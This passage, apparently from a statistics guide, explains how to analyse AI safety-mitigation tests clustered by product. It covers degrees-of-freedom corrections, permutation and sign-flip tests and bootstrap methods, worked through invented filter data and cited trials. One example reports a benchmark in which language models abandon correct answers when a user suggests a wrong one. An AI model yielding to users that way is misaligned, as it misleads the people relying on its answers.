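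A single summary figure requires a choice of weights. Equal weights give an average change of −4.0 points, with an interval from −4.8 to −3.2. But if product B handles 80% of the company's traffic and the others 5% each, the filter prevents only 2.5 harmful responses per 100 prompts. The company can choose whichever weights fit its purpose, as long as it states them. A regression with cluster indicators but no interaction automatically gives more weight to products whose data are more informative.

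### Claims about a sixth product

In the original test, the filter reduced harmful responses in product F by only 1 point, well outside the interval from −4.8 to −3.2. This doesn't contradict the interval, which estimates the average change across products A to E.

Generalizing to other products brings back the term with ω². The estimate of ω² from the five changes, after subtracting the noise from the prompts, is about 0.7. The standard error of the average change is 0.39 if the five products are all there are, 0.48 if they are a random five of ten, and 0.55 if they come from a very large population. In the last case, a t interval with 4 degrees of freedom runs from −5.5 to −2.5, about twice as wide as the fixed-product interval. That interval is for the average change in the population. The interval for the change that a 500-prompt test would find in one new product is wider, from about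 −7.7 to −0.3, assuming that effects vary normally and that the new product comes from the same population.

The gap between the two targets can be much larger in real evaluations. *AfriSyCo* (Awuni, Gyening and Owusu, 2026) tested whether seven language models abandon a correct answer when a user suggests a wrong one. It used questions in six African languages and three prompt families, which are different wordings of the user's suggestion. It explicitly treated the models, languages and prompt families as fixed, and its main interval reflects only the choice of 100 source questions. Presenting the wrong answer as correct rather than merely possible raised the rate at which models chose it by 30.4 points (interval 28.4 to 32.3).

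The effect was 42.5 points in one prompt family, 28.5 in another and 20.1 in the third. When Awuni and colleagues resampled the prompt families as well as the questions, the interval widened to 20.7 to 42.0 points. They call this a sensitivity analysis because three families are too few to represent all possible wordings. A t interval on the three family averages, with 2 degrees of freedom, would run from about 2 to 58 points.

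Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, argue that evaluators who want general conclusions should account for variation between languages. They tested four language models on a multilingual question-answering benchmark. A model's scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 12 points between languages, compared with an average of 0.7 to 1.5 points across repeated runs in the same language. Treating the languages as fixed would therefore make the standard error of a model's average score 4 to 15 times smaller. But these figures describe variation in performance levels, and part of it would cancel in a test that compares results with and without a mitigation in each language.

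### When each product has only one version

In a whole-cluster design, the company can't estimate a separate effect for each product, because it never observes the same product with and without the filter. The regression with cluster indicators has no unique solution either, because six product averages would have to determine six baselines and an effect. In the first invented test, the filter was on in products D, E and F, which had harmful-response rates of 6%, 9% and 3%. Those data fit perfectly whether the filter did nothing or lowered the rates by 10 percentage points, from 16%, 19% and 13%.

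The fixed-effect estimator, which allows each cluster its own baseline, relies on the treatment varying within clusters. Abadie and colleagues note that it is undefined without such variation.

Without the cluster indicators, the analysis answers a different question. The standard error from the prompts describes how precisely the company has measured the 5-point gap between the two groups of products. With 50,000 prompts in each product, the interval would be −5.2 to −4.8, which excludes −3.5, the filter's average effect in the within-cluster test of all six products.

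The second half of Abadie and colleagues' rule applies here. Even if the six products are the whole target, the company assigned the filter by product, and a different assignment would have produced a different result. There are 20 ways to choose three products out of six. With the invented rates, and enough prompts to make every rate exact, the estimated effect ranges from −8.3 points (filter on in B, D and F) to +1.3 (filter on in A, C and E). In two of the 20 assignments, the filter appears to increase harm. The standard deviation of the estimates is 2.5 points, whereas the standard error from 50,000 prompts per product is 0.1.

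In the census data, when Abadie and colleagues replaced each person's college attendance with an indicator for whether at least 55% of residents in their state had some college education, the clustered standard error was 0.0312, about 26 times the unclustered one. Their new estimator doesn't help here, because it requires the treatment to vary within clusters. Even if the company is interested only in its six tested products, it still has to compare three product averages with three others, using a standard error with 4 degrees of freedom.

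## The case for a mixed model with corrected degrees of freedom

A company that plans to put the filter into next year's products needs a conclusion about products it hasn't built yet. One view is that the analyst should treat the six tested products as a sample, use every prompt from them, and base the test's cutoff on the number of products. A GLMM with a random intercept for each product already does the first two. Its usual Wald test takes the cutoff from a normal distribution, so the analyst instead uses a t or F distribution with few degrees of freedom.

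*Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* traces this correction to Cornfield (1978), probably the first methodological paper on cluster-randomized trials, which described two penalties for randomizing clusters. Most researchers know about the first, the design effect, but far fewer know about the second, the loss of degrees of freedom. The guide recommends t-tests when there are fewer than about 40 independent observations and advises researchers always to consider a small-sample correction. The US NIH, which funds medical research, likewise bases the degrees of freedom on the number of groups, because the information about between-group variance comes from the groups.

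### What the full model adds

An analyst could satisfy the same principle by averaging each product's results and running a t-test on the averages. Supporters of the mixed model prefer it for three reasons. The first is that it accounts for unequal cluster sizes. Thompson and colleagues approximate the variance of a cluster's observed log odds by τ² + 1/[n p(1 − p)], where n is the number of observations and p is the outcome's rate. With τ² = 0.17 and a 10% rate of harmful responses, the variance is 0.176 for a product with 2,000 prompts and 0.392 for one with 50. A mixed model weights products roughly by the inverse of these variances, so the larger product gets 2.2 times the weight of the smaller one. A plain average would weight them equally, and pooling the prompts would give the larger product 40 times the weight.

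In simulations by Thompson and colleagues, a mixed model had on average 10% higher power than an unweighted analysis of cluster summaries when cluster sizes varied widely. With equal sizes its power was 2% lower, so an evaluator who can run 500 prompts in every product has little to gain from the mixed model's weighting of clusters.

The second reason is that a mixed model can adjust for covariates of both prompts, such as length or type of harm, and products in the same regression. Qiu and colleagues illustrate why this is useful with PROUD, a trial of nurse-managed care for opioid addiction with 1,988 patients in 12 clinics. After the trial, 3.3% of patients in the intervention clinics and 6.6% in the control clinics had received sustained treatment, an odds ratio of about 0.48. But the clinics already differed before the trial, with rates of 3.2% and 6.9%. Adjusting for the baseline outcome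 moved the odds ratio to 0.59.

Third, the model estimates τ², which the company can use to plan its next test. If τ² is 0.17 and each product supplies 500 prompts, the company would need about 16 products in a whole-cluster design for an 80% chance of detecting a filter that halves the odds of harm from a 10% baseline. An estimate of τ² from six products is rough, so the company should repeat the calculation with larger and smaller values.

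### Three ways to count degrees of freedom

A whole-cluster test with 10 products and 100 prompts in each has K = 10 and N = 1,000 observations. Its regression has two fixed-effect coefficients, the intercept and the effect of the filter. Statisticians write this number as rank(X), where X is the table of fixed-effect variables with one row per observation.

| Rule | Formula for the filter's effect | DDF | Cut-off for t |
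|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | N − rank(X) | 998 | 1.96 |
| Containment | N − K | 990 | 1.96 |
| Between-within | K − 2 | 8 | 2.31 |
| Satterthwaite | 2V² / Var(V̂) | about 8 | about 2.31 |
| Kenward-Roger | as Satterthwaite, with an adjusted standard error | about 8 | about 2.31 |

The residual rule counts every prompt as an independent observation. It suits an ordinary regression without clusters.

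The containment method sets the degrees of freedom using a random effect that contains the fixed effect, such as a random slope for the filter. It counts the independent columns that this random effect adds to the model, and if several random effects qualify, it takes the smallest count. A model with only a random intercept has no such term, so the method instead uses N minus the rank of all the fixed and random columns together. Here that rank is 10, because the ten product indicators already determine the intercept and the filter column. The result is 1,000 − 10 = 990, which Li and Redden write as N − K, and subtracting the 10 makes no practical difference to the test.

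The number of degrees of freedom can also depend on how the analyst arranges the data. On SAS's user forum, Henry and another contributor discussed a model that had 14 degrees of freedom by default when the data were entered as events out of trials, and 487 when they were entered as individual outcomes with frequencies.

The between-within rule splits the residual degrees of freedom into a part for differences between clusters and a part for differences within them. In the example, 998 splits into 8 and 990. A predictor that never changes within a cluster gets 8 degrees of freedom, and one that does change gets 990. The filter therefore gets K − 2 in a whole-cluster design. In a within-cluster design, the rule would give it the larger, within-cluster number, even if the filter's effect varies from product to product.

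This rule is ambiguous when the model includes covariates. One version subtracts the number of all fixed-effect coefficients from K, and the other subtracts only the number for cluster-level variables. The two versions agree when every covariate describes a whole cluster, but they differed widely in one PROUD analysis, where the model had 11 coefficients, nine of them for patient-level variables. With 12 clinics, the first version leaves 1 degree of freedom and a cut-off of 12.7, whereas the second leaves 10 and a cut-off of 2.23. The estimated log odds ratio was −0.56 with a standard error of 0.27, which gives a p-value of about 0.29 with the first version and 0.06 with the second. When Qiu and colleagues added another 14 patient-level coefficients, the first version was undefined.

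The second version fits the reasoning behind the rule better, because adjusting for a prompt's length uses up hardly any of the information about differences between products. Neither version makes it safe to add many covariates when there are few clusters. Qiu and colleagues recommend using at most two degrees of freedom for covariates in the primary analysis.

### Satterthwaite: matching the variance of a variance

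Between-within DDF come from counting clusters. Satterthwaite's method estimates the DDF from the precision of the standard error. Let V be the true variance of the estimated effect and V̂ its estimate. A t distribution with ν degrees of freedom arises when V̂ behaves like V multiplied by a chi-squared variable and divided by ν. Such a quantity has these first two moments:

mean = V,  variance = 2V²/ν

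The method chooses the ν that makes this variance equal the actual variance of V̂:

ν = 2V² / Var(V̂)

When V̂ has a small variance, ν is large and the t distribution is nearly normal. As that variance grows, ν falls and the cut-off becomes stricter.

The analyst knows neither V nor Var(V̂), so the software substitutes V̂ for V and approximates Var(V̂) by the delta method, which multiplies the squared slope of V with respect to τ² by the estimated variance of τ²'s estimate. With several variance components, the method uses a slope for each component and the estimated covariance matrix of their estimates, as SAS's *The GLIMMIX Procedure* explains for its own implementation.

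When products are of equal size and have very many prompts, the restricted likelihood estimate of V is 4S/[K(K − 2)], where S is the sum of squared deviations from the arm averages. S/τ² has a chi-squared distribution with K − 2 degrees of freedom, so Var(V̂) is 2V²/(K − 2) and ν is exactly K − 2. The between-within and Satterthwaite methods agree in this case.

They separate when cluster sizes differ. Suppose each arm has five products, with 300, 100, 50, 30 and 20 prompts. The total is still 1,000 and the between-within DDF are still 8. The Satterthwaite DDF now depend on the estimate of τ². The figures below assume a 10% rate of harmful responses and treat the noise from the prompts as known:

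| Estimate of τ² | Satterthwaite DDF | Cut-off for t | Kenward-Roger increase in the standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.7 | 2.87 | 13% |
| 0.17 | 5.9 | 2.46 | 5% |
| 0.50 | 7.3 | 2.35 | 1% |

When τ² is large, the products count almost equally and all ten contribute to the variance estimate. When τ² is small, the largest product in each arm dominates the average, and the effective number of products falls. The method is therefore strictest when the estimate of τ² is low, which is also when the standard error is most likely to be too small. It can be too strict. In Li and Redden's simulations, it made tests too conservative when clusters were few and unequal.

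The degrees-of-freedom calculation can fail when the estimate of τ² is exactly zero. If the matrix of variances for the variance components is singular, SAS leaves any component estimated at zero out of the degrees-of-freedom adjustment and writes a message to the log. The adjustment then no longer accounts for uncertainty in τ². An analyst who sees this message shouldn't rely on the printed degrees of freedom.

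### Kenward-Roger: adjusting the standard error as well

Satterthwaite's method does not change the standard error, which tends to be too small with few clusters for two reasons. First, the usual formula gives the variance the estimated effect would have if τ² were known. Because τ² is estimated, the weights on the products are too, and their errors make the estimated effect more variable. Second, the formula is nonlinear in τ², so inserting even an unbiased estimate of τ² gives a biased variance.

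The Kenward-Roger method estimates both errors and adds a correction to the variance. The correction grows with the uncertainty in τ² and how strongly the weights depend on it. When clusters are equal in size, the weights don't depend on τ², and the correction is zero for a balanced comparison with normal outcomes. For the unequally sized products in the table, the correction increases the standard error by 1% to 13%. Watson (2023), in *Generalised Linear Mixed Model Specification, Analysis, Fitting, and Optimal Design in R*, cautions that the method can overestimate the standard error in very small samples.

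The method then finds the degrees of freedom by matching moments. It starts from the Wald F statistic, which for a single effect is the squared Wald ratio, calculated here with the corrected variance. It multiplies F by a scaling factor λ and chooses λ and d so that λF has the same mean and variance as an F distribution with r and d degrees of freedom:

mean = d / (d − 2)

variance = 2 [d / (d − 2)]² × (r + d − 2) / [r(d − 4)]

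Here r is the number of effects tested together and d is the Kenward-Roger DDF. For one effect, d equals the Satterthwaite DDF, so the two methods differ only in the standard error. For a joint test, such as a comparison of three versions of a filter with no filter, their DDF can also differ.

The variance formula has d − 4 in its denominator, so an F distribution with 4 DDF, the natural number for six products, has no finite variance to match. With 2 DDF, the number for four products, it has no finite mean either. The software can still return Satterthwaite's value for a single effect, but the argument for moment matching is weakest at these sizes. The computation can also fail. *Cluster randomized crossover trials with very few clusters but multiple periods* (2026) left both methods out of its simulations because preliminary runs were slow and unstable, particularly when a variance estimate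 was near zero. Its models were linear, so these problems arose even without the extra difficulties of binary or count outcomes.

### A likelihood-ratio test with an F cut-off

Both methods start from a Wald statistic. Qiu and colleagues also applied between-within DDF to the LRT. The statistic stays the same, but the analyst compares it with an F distribution with 1 and K − 2 degrees of freedom instead of a chi-squared distribution with 1 degree of freedom. The cut-off rises from 3.84 to 5.32 (2.306 squared) with ten products, and to 7.71 with six.

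Li and Redden advise against LRTs in small samples, while Qiu and colleagues found that this version performed better than the corresponding Wald test in many of their scenarios. The formulas for large, equal clusters help to explain why. Applying the new cut-offs to the maximum-likelihood Wald statistic and the LRT statistic gives these type I error rates:

| Clusters (K) | Maximum-likelihood Wald test, t cut-off | LRT, F cut-off |
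|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 8.6% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 4.5% |
| 20 | 6.2% | 4.9% |

The t cut-off allows for the uncertainty in τ² but doesn't remove the downward bias of its maximum-likelihood estimate, so the Wald test still rejects too often. The logarithm in the LRT formula shrinks large values of the statistic, which more than offsets the bias. With four clusters the LRT almost never rejects, but with ten or more its error rate is close to 5%. A Wald test based on restricted likelihood has an error rate of exactly 5% in this idealized case, because its statistic is the ordinary two-sample t-statistic.

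For the six invented products in the whole-cluster test, the uncorrected maximum-likelihood Wald test gives p = 0.03. Using 4 degrees of freedom raises this to 0.10. The likelihood-ratio test with an F cut-off gives 0.14, close to the 0.16 from the restricted-likelihood Wald test. None of the three corrected tests supports a claim that the filter works.

### A trial with 26 general practices

Li and Redden compared the five DDF rules on a trial of breast screening in Newham, London. Reception staff in 12 general practices learned to contact women who hadn't responded to a first invitation, and 14 other practices received no training or advice. The trial included 2,064 women, and the practices varied widely in size, with a standard deviation equal to 71% of the mean. The estimated ICC was 0.026, and the estimated log odds ratio for attending screening was 0.952, an odds ratio of 2.6.

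| Rule | Standard error | DDF | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.4485 | 2,062 | 0.0340 |
| Containment | 0.4485 | 2,038 | 0.0340 |
| Between-within | 0.4485 | 24 | 0.0444 |
| Satterthwaite | 0.4485 | 20.85 | 0.0460 |
| Kenward-Roger | 0.4507 | 20.85 | 0.0469 |

The data, the estimate and the fitted model are the same in every row. Basing the degrees of freedom on the number of practices instead of the number of women increases the p-value by about a third. Satterthwaite's method then reduces the 24 degrees of freedom by 3 because the practices differ in size, and the Kenward-Roger adjustment makes the standard error 0.5% larger. All five p-values are below 0.05, but 0.034 overstates the evidence. With between-within DDF, the 95% interval for the odds ratio is about 1.03 to 6.5.

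Li and Redden prefer the between-within result because that method's type I error rate stayed closest to 5% in their simulations. It differs only slightly here from the results of the other two small-sample methods, but 26 clusters are more than most mitigation tests have. With the same estimate and standard error, the between-within p-value would have been 0.067 with ten practices and 0.10 with six. The residual p-value would still have been about 0.034 with six practices.

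### From normal outcomes to binary and count outcomes

Kenward and Roger derived their method for linear models with normal outcomes, fitted by restricted likelihood. The usual way to apply it to a GLMM is through restricted pseudo-likelihood, which fits a linear mixed model to a pseudo-outcome. For a binary outcome y with fitted probability p, the pseudo-outcome is

z = log[p / (1 − p)] + (y − p) / [p(1 − p)]

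Software can apply the correction to the last linear model in the sequence as if z were the original data, but z differs from a normal outcome in several ways. At a fitted probability of 10%, it takes only two values, 7.8 for a harmful response and −3.3 for a harmless one. An average over 500 prompts is close to normal, but an average over 20 is not, and neither is an average over 500 when only two responses are harmful. The variance of z depends on p, which has to be estimated, whereas the linear theory assumes that the weights calculated from p are known. And z changes with the estimates of the filter's effect and the random intercepts, so it has a source of uncertainty that ordinary data don't have.

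Statisticians therefore have to judge the method for GLMMs by simulation. In *Denominator df in glmer* (2018), a thread on an R mailing list, a contributor recalls that Walt Stroup's textbook describes Kenward-Roger as working fairly well for GLMMs, though without much theoretical justification. SAS's manual similarly acknowledges that researchers have not extensively studied the small-sample properties of Satterthwaite's approximation for the models that GLIMMIX fits.

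Both corrections also need restricted maximum likelihood. With ordinary maximum likelihood and large, equal clusters, Satterthwaite's formula gives K degrees of freedom instead of K − 2, and the standard error is too small. With six products, the test would use 6 degrees of freedom instead of 4. Its type I error rate would be 12%, hardly better than that of an uncorrected LRT, but the output would still label it a "Satterthwaite" t-test.

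### What current software offers

SAS's GLIMMIX procedure offers the widest choice, with all five rules, a second version of Kenward-Roger for more complicated covariance structures, and an option to enter the degrees of freedom by hand. Thompson and colleagues used it for restricted pseudo-likelihood, the only one of their two fitting methods that allowed Satterthwaite and Kenward-Roger. But the default for a model with a random intercept is containment, which gives 990 degrees of freedom in the ten-product example. According to SAS, the between-within option has no effect unless the procedure processes the data by subjects, which here means clusters.

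The R package glmmTMB, which fits GLMMs with the Laplace approximation, added experimental versions of Satterthwaite and Kenward-Roger in version 1.1.13 in October 2025. It still uses the normal distribution by default. The help page for the next version, glmmTMB's *dof_KR* (2026), says that users shouldn't apply Kenward-Roger to maximum-likelihood fits. It also warns, "Use at your own risk for GLMMs!", because the developers have tested the method only for linear models.

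In that version, the summary function ignored a request for Kenward-Roger after a maximum-likelihood fit. Version 1.1.15 stops with an error instead, and consistently warns about either correction when the outcome isn't normal. Users can request restricted estimation, which integrates both the fixed and random effects out of the likelihood. glmmTMB doesn't offer the between-within rule.

The most widely used R package for mixed models is lme4, which was at version 2.1-0 in November (R Project, 2026). Add-on packages supply the corrections for its linear models. The summary method in lmerTest uses Satterthwaite by default and offers Kenward-Roger (*Summary Method for Linear Mixed Models*). Halekoh and Højsgaard (2025) provide both in *pbkrtest*, but for lme4's GLMMs they provide the parametric bootstrap, a simulation-based test. The *parameters* package offers between-within DDF. *Increased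 risk of type I errors for detecting heterogeneity of treatment effects* used it to apply between-within DDF to Wald tests of binary and count outcomes.

R users who want a restricted fit have two other options. Thompson and colleagues point to the function glmmPQL, which implements a method similar to restricted pseudo-likelihood. Watson's package glmmrBase fits GLMMs by repeatedly simulating the random effects and can apply the Kenward-Roger adjustment. The package has no formal restricted likelihood, but Watson argues that its variance estimates can be used in place of restricted ones.

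Stata's *estat df* describes a Stata 19 command that calculates degrees of freedom by five methods. Two of them, Satterthwaite and Kenward-Roger, are available only if the model was fitted by restricted likelihood. The command works only after *mixed*, which fits linear models. Stata also fits GLMMs, but Thompson and colleagues knew of no way to fit them in Stata by restricted pseudo-likelihood.

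An evaluator who uses lme4 or Stata can still apply the between-within rule by hand, since it needs only the number of clusters. The easiest way is to divide the printed coefficient by its standard error and look up the ratio in a t distribution with K − 2 degrees of freedom, but this keeps the maximum-likelihood standard error, which is too small. The LRT with an F cut-off avoids that standard error and needs only the two models' log-likelihoods. Both fits must use maximum likelihood, because restricted likelihoods aren't comparable between models with different fixed effects.

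## The case for one number per cluster, permutation or simulation

A corrected GLMM test with six products relies on approximations for the likelihood, for τ² and often for the degrees of freedom. Another view is that with so few clusters the drawbacks of these approximations outweigh their benefits, and that the analyst should choose a test whose validity is easy to see. The simplest option reduces each product to one number. Permutation tests compare the observed result with the results that other assignments of the filter would have given. Two other methods keep the GLMM but replace or rescale its large-sample cut-off.

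### A t-test on the cluster summaries

Thompson and colleagues summarize each cluster by its log odds, after adding half an event and half a non-event:

ℓᵢ = log[(yᵢ + 0.5) / (nᵢ − yᵢ + 0.5)]

Here yᵢ is the number of harmful responses among the nᵢ prompts in product i. Without the added halves, a product with no harmful responses would have a log odds of minus infinity. For the six products in the whole-cluster test, with 500 prompts each, the summaries are:

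| Product | Filter | Harmful responses | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | off | 70 | −1.81 |
| B | off | 35 | −2.57 |
| C | off | 60 | −1.99 |
| D | on | 30 | −2.74 |
| E | on | 45 | −2.30 |
| F | on | 15 | −3.44 |

The rest is an ordinary two-sample t-test with K − 2 degrees of freedom. The averages are −2.12 without the filter and −2.83 with it, a difference of −0.71, or an odds ratio of 0.49. The squared deviations from the two averages add up to 0.98, so the pooled variance is 0.98/4 = 0.246 and the standard error is √[0.246 × (1/3 + 1/3)] = 0.405. The t-statistic is −1.74, which gives p = 0.16 with 4 degrees of freedom and a 95% interval for the odds ratio of 0.16 to 1.52. This result matches the corrected restricted-likelihood test and requires only a spreadsheet.

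The test gives every product the same weight. When products differ in size, the analyst can instead weight each product by nᵢ / [1 + (nᵢ − 1) × ICC], the inverse-variance weight that a mixed model uses. But the analyst has to estimate the ICC from the same few clusters. If the estimate is zero, the weights become proportional to the number of prompts, and one or two large products can determine the result. The t-test would still use K − 2 degrees of freedom, as if the weights were known.

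In Thompson and colleagues' simulations with 8 to 30 clusters, the weighted test rejected too often in 10% of scenarios where cluster sizes varied moderately and in 20% of those where they varied widely. With about ten observations per cluster and an outcome rate of 10%, it rejected too often in 67% of scenarios, and its standard error was up to 46% too small. The unweighted test rejected too often in 1% of all scenarios.

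Rare events can also bias the unweighted estimate. In the scenarios with about ten observations per cluster and a 10% event rate, many clusters had no events, and the estimate was too close to zero by about half its standard deviation. The type I error rate stayed near 5%, because when the treatment has no effect, the bias is the same in both arms and cancels out. When the treatment worked, the confidence intervals often missed the true effect.

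The number of harmful responses per product matters more here than the number of prompts. Suppose a filter halves the rate of harm from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000, and each product has 500 prompts. The average difference in the ℓᵢ then corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.68, so a filter that removes half the harm appears to remove about a third. If the rate instead falls from 1% to 0.5%, the average difference corresponds to 0.50 and the bias nearly vanishes. Hanada and Sugimoto (2025), in *Random-Effects Meta-Analysis via Generalized Linear Mixed Models*, show why 0.5 is a good amount to add to each count. The largest term in the bias of a log odds ratio is proportional to ½ − a, where a is the amount added, so it disappears at a = ½. The smaller terms remain and matter when the expected count is around one, and adding more products doesn't reduce the bias.

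### Permutation tests

If the filter has no effect in any product, each product would have produced the same results whether the filter was on or off. The analyst can therefore relabel the products in every way the random assignment allowed and recalculate the difference each time. The p-value is the proportion of these differences that are at least as large as the observed one. This test requires no estimate of τ² and no assumption that the products follow a normal distribution.

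There are 20 ways to choose three of the six products for the filter. Only one choice (B, D and F) gives a larger reduction than the actual one. Swapping the filtered and unfiltered products in either of these two choices gives an equally large increase, so the two-sided p-value is 4/20 = 0.20.

With so few assignments, the p-value has a floor. Even if the filter eliminated nearly all harm in D, E and F, the actual assignment and its mirror image would still count, so the p-value could never fall below 2/20 = 0.10. A within-cluster test has a different floor, because the analyst reverses the sign of each product's change instead of reassigning whole products:

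| Clusters (K) | Ways to assign half the clusters | Smallest two-sided p | Ways to flip the signs | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.33 | 16 | 0.125 |
| 6 | 20 | 0.10 | 64 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 70 | 0.029 | 256 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 252 | 0.008 | 1,024 | 0.002 |

With five clusters there are 32 sign flips, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625. A sign-flip test therefore needs at least six clusters to reach significance at the 5% level. A whole-cluster permutation test with equal arms needs at least four clusters per arm.

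Permuting the 3,000 individual prompts would avoid the floor, but the test would be invalid. *Analyzing nested experimental designs* explains the mistake using cells grown in separate wells. A permutation test assumes exchangeability, which means that if the treatment does nothing, swapping the labels doesn't change the distribution of the data. Cells from different wells are not exchangeable, and neither are prompts from different products.

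The relabelling must also follow the actual randomization. *Permutation‐based multiple testing corrections for P‐values and confidence intervals* defines the permitted relabellings as all the assignments that the randomization could have generated, and uses them to set the cut-offs for Bonferroni and similar corrections when a trial has several outcomes. Some trials exclude unbalanced assignments in advance, a method called covariate-constrained randomization. The HEALing Communities Study, a trial of measures against opioid addiction, used it, according to *Performance of model-based vs. permutation tests*. If a company with six products accepted only 10 of the 20 assignments as balanced, and the mirror image of each accepted assignment was also accepted, the smallest possible p-value would rise to 0.20.

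If the company chose which products got the filter, for example by switching it on where it expected the most harm, randomization doesn't justify the test. The analyst must instead assume that the six results are exchangeable, which requires equal variances as well as equal averages. Even random assignment guarantees the error rate only for the hypothesis that the filter changes nothing in any product. The guarantee doesn't cover a filter that helps in some products and does harm in others, with an average effect of zero.

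Suppose that such a filter makes results vary widely across the four products that have it, while results for the four products without it are almost identical. The permutation p-value takes its minimum value of 2/70 whenever the four variable products all fall above or all fall below the other four. This happens in 2 of every 16 studies, so a test with a nominal rate of 5% rejects 12.5% of the time even though the average effect is zero.

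*Permutation inference with a finite number of heterogeneous clusters* (Hagemann, 2019) corrects for this by lowering the p-value cutoff until the false-positive rate stays within the intended level for any combination of variances. The correction assumes large clusters whose summaries are approximately normal. For a one-sided test at 10%, the analyst rejects only if the ordinary permutation p-value is at most 0.043 with four clusters per arm, or 0.090 with nine. A two-sided 5% test with this guarantee needs at least six clusters per arm, more than many mitigation tests have.

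### Flipping signs within clusters

*On the Implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models* (Cai, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the sign-flip test for data from a few large clusters. The analyst estimates the effect separately in each cluster, multiplies each estimate by the square root of that cluster's number of observations, and averages the results. The analyst then recalculates the average for every combination of plus and minus signs on these scaled estimates. The p-value is the share of combinations whose average is at least as far from zero as the original. With more than about ten clusters, a random sample of 1,000 combinations is enough if it includes the original one.

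In the within-cluster test of the filter, all six products improved, by 5, 2, 5, 4, 4 and 1 points. Flipping some but not all of the signs would bring the average closer to zero, so the p-value is the smallest possible with six products, 2/64 = 0.031. It would be the same if every improvement were ten times as large. A t-test on the six changes also uses their sizes and gives p = 0.003, but it assumes that effects are normally distributed across products.

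A confidence interval contains every effect size that the test would not reject. With six clusters, the 95% interval from the sign-flip test is the range of the cluster estimates, here from −5 to −1 points. The t interval runs from −5.2 to −1.8.

The sign-flip test assumes that clusters are independent and that estimation errors are symmetric around zero. The variances can differ across clusters, so one product with a noisy estimate doesn't invalidate the test. With hundreds of prompts per product, sampling noise is close to symmetric. For a claim about products in general, however, the true effects must also vary symmetrically. A filter that helps slightly in most products but fails badly in a few would violate this condition.

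The test also requires an estimate of the effect in every cluster, which isn't available when each cluster is assigned entirely to one condition. *Combining Clusters for the Approximate Randomization Test* (2025) covers merging clusters until each merged cluster contains both conditions. Cai and colleagues give the example of a trial that randomized schools in matched pairs, which makes each pair a natural unit. But six products make only three pairs, which raises the smallest possible p-value to 2/8 = 0.25. Hagemann objects that pairing halves an already small number of clusters and, without matched randomization, leaves the analyst to choose the pairs.

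### Simulating the null distribution

The parametric bootstrap keeps the GLMM and its likelihood-ratio statistic but obtains the cut-off by simulation. For a whole-cluster test it works as follows:

1. Fit the model with and without the filter's effect, and record the LRT statistic.
2. Take β₀ and τ² from the model without the effect.
3. Draw a new random intercept for each product from a normal distribution with variance τ², and use it to simulate a new response to every prompt.
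4. Fit both models to the simulated data and record the LRT statistic again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, say 999. The p-value is the number of simulated statistics at least as large as the observed one, plus 1, divided by the number of simulations plus 1.

When products are equal in size and have very many prompts, this procedure is exact apart from simulation noise. The LRT statistic then depends only on t and K, so its distribution under the null hypothesis doesn't involve τ², and a poor estimate in step 2 doesn't affect the test. With fewer prompts, the distribution depends on τ², and an estimate that is too low makes the simulated products more alike than the real ones. The simulated statistics then tend to be too small, so the observed one looks more unusual than it is.

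Golzarri-Arroyo, Dickinson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of the type I error rate when using parametric bootstrap analysis*, measured the consequences for binary outcomes. They started from a case study with four clusters of 100 people and repeated the simulation with 10, 20 and 30 clusters, using 2,000 datasets each time. They analysed the data with a random-intercept GLMM and pbkrtest, the R package by Halekoh and Højsgaard. Averaged over all ICC values, the type I error rates were:

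| Clusters | Type I error rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 9.1% |
| 10 | 5.5% |
| 20 | 4.9% |
| 30 | 5.0% |

The four-cluster rates were worst, at 9.1% to 36.5%, in datasets where the model estimated the ICC as zero. In their summary of the paper, Golzarri-Arroyo and colleagues attribute the inflation to the package resampling observations without regard to clusters. An estimate of zero has this effect because every random intercept drawn in step 3 is then also zero.

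With four clusters of 100 observations each, an ICC of 0.03 and roughly normal cluster averages, maximum likelihood estimates τ² as zero in about 40% of studies. The design effect is about 4, so the true standard error is about twice the one calculated by ignoring the clusters. Cluster averages can be close together within each arm even when the gap between the arms is large, so in the studies where τ² is estimated as zero, a test that ignored the clusters would still reject a true null hypothesis about a third of the time.

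Golzarri-Arroyo and colleagues conclude that the method isn't valid with few clusters. Their results firmly support this for four clusters, but with ten the error rate was only half a percentage point above the nominal rate. An evaluator with ten products and hundreds of prompts in each could reasonably use the bootstrap, as long as the estimate of τ² isn't zero.

### Rescaling the likelihood-ratio statistic

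With few clusters, the LRT statistic is on average larger than the chi-squared distribution implies. A Bartlett correction divides it by an approximation to its average under the null hypothesis. The exact formula needs third and fourth derivatives of the likelihood, which are hard to obtain for a GLMM. Hanada and Sugimoto instead borrow a simpler formula from models with normal outcomes. Their application is meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies, so each study is a cluster:

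corrected LRT = LRT / (1 + 2C)

C = Σvᵢ⁻³ / (Σvᵢ⁻¹ × Σvᵢ⁻²)

Here vᵢ is the variance of cluster i's estimate, including τ². If all the variances are equal, C is 1/K and the analyst divides by 1 + 2/K, which is 1.4 for five clusters and 1.04 for 50. Unlike the bootstrap, the correction needs no repeated fitting.

Hanada and Sugimoto simulated 10,000 meta-analyses per setting with binary, Poisson and gamma outcomes. Each meta-analysis had 5 to 50 studies with 15 to 150 participants each, and for meta-analyses of five studies they also varied τ² from 0.5 to 2. Intervals from the uncorrected LRT contained the true value less than 95% of the time when there were few studies. The corrected intervals kept 95% coverage for every outcome type, number of studies and value of τ². Methods that assumed normally distributed study estimates did worse as the number of binary or Poisson studies grew, because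 their intervals narrowed around a biased estimate.

These simulations estimated one overall average, not a difference between two groups of clusters. For a single average over five large, equal clusters, the correction reduces the LRT's error rate from 9.8% to 5.0%. The correction's formula stays the same when the model includes covariates, although each additional coefficient leaves less information for estimating τ². In a whole-cluster test with six large products, the correction would lower the error rate only from 13.1% to 8.1%, so it is better suited to averaging the effects from a within-cluster design.

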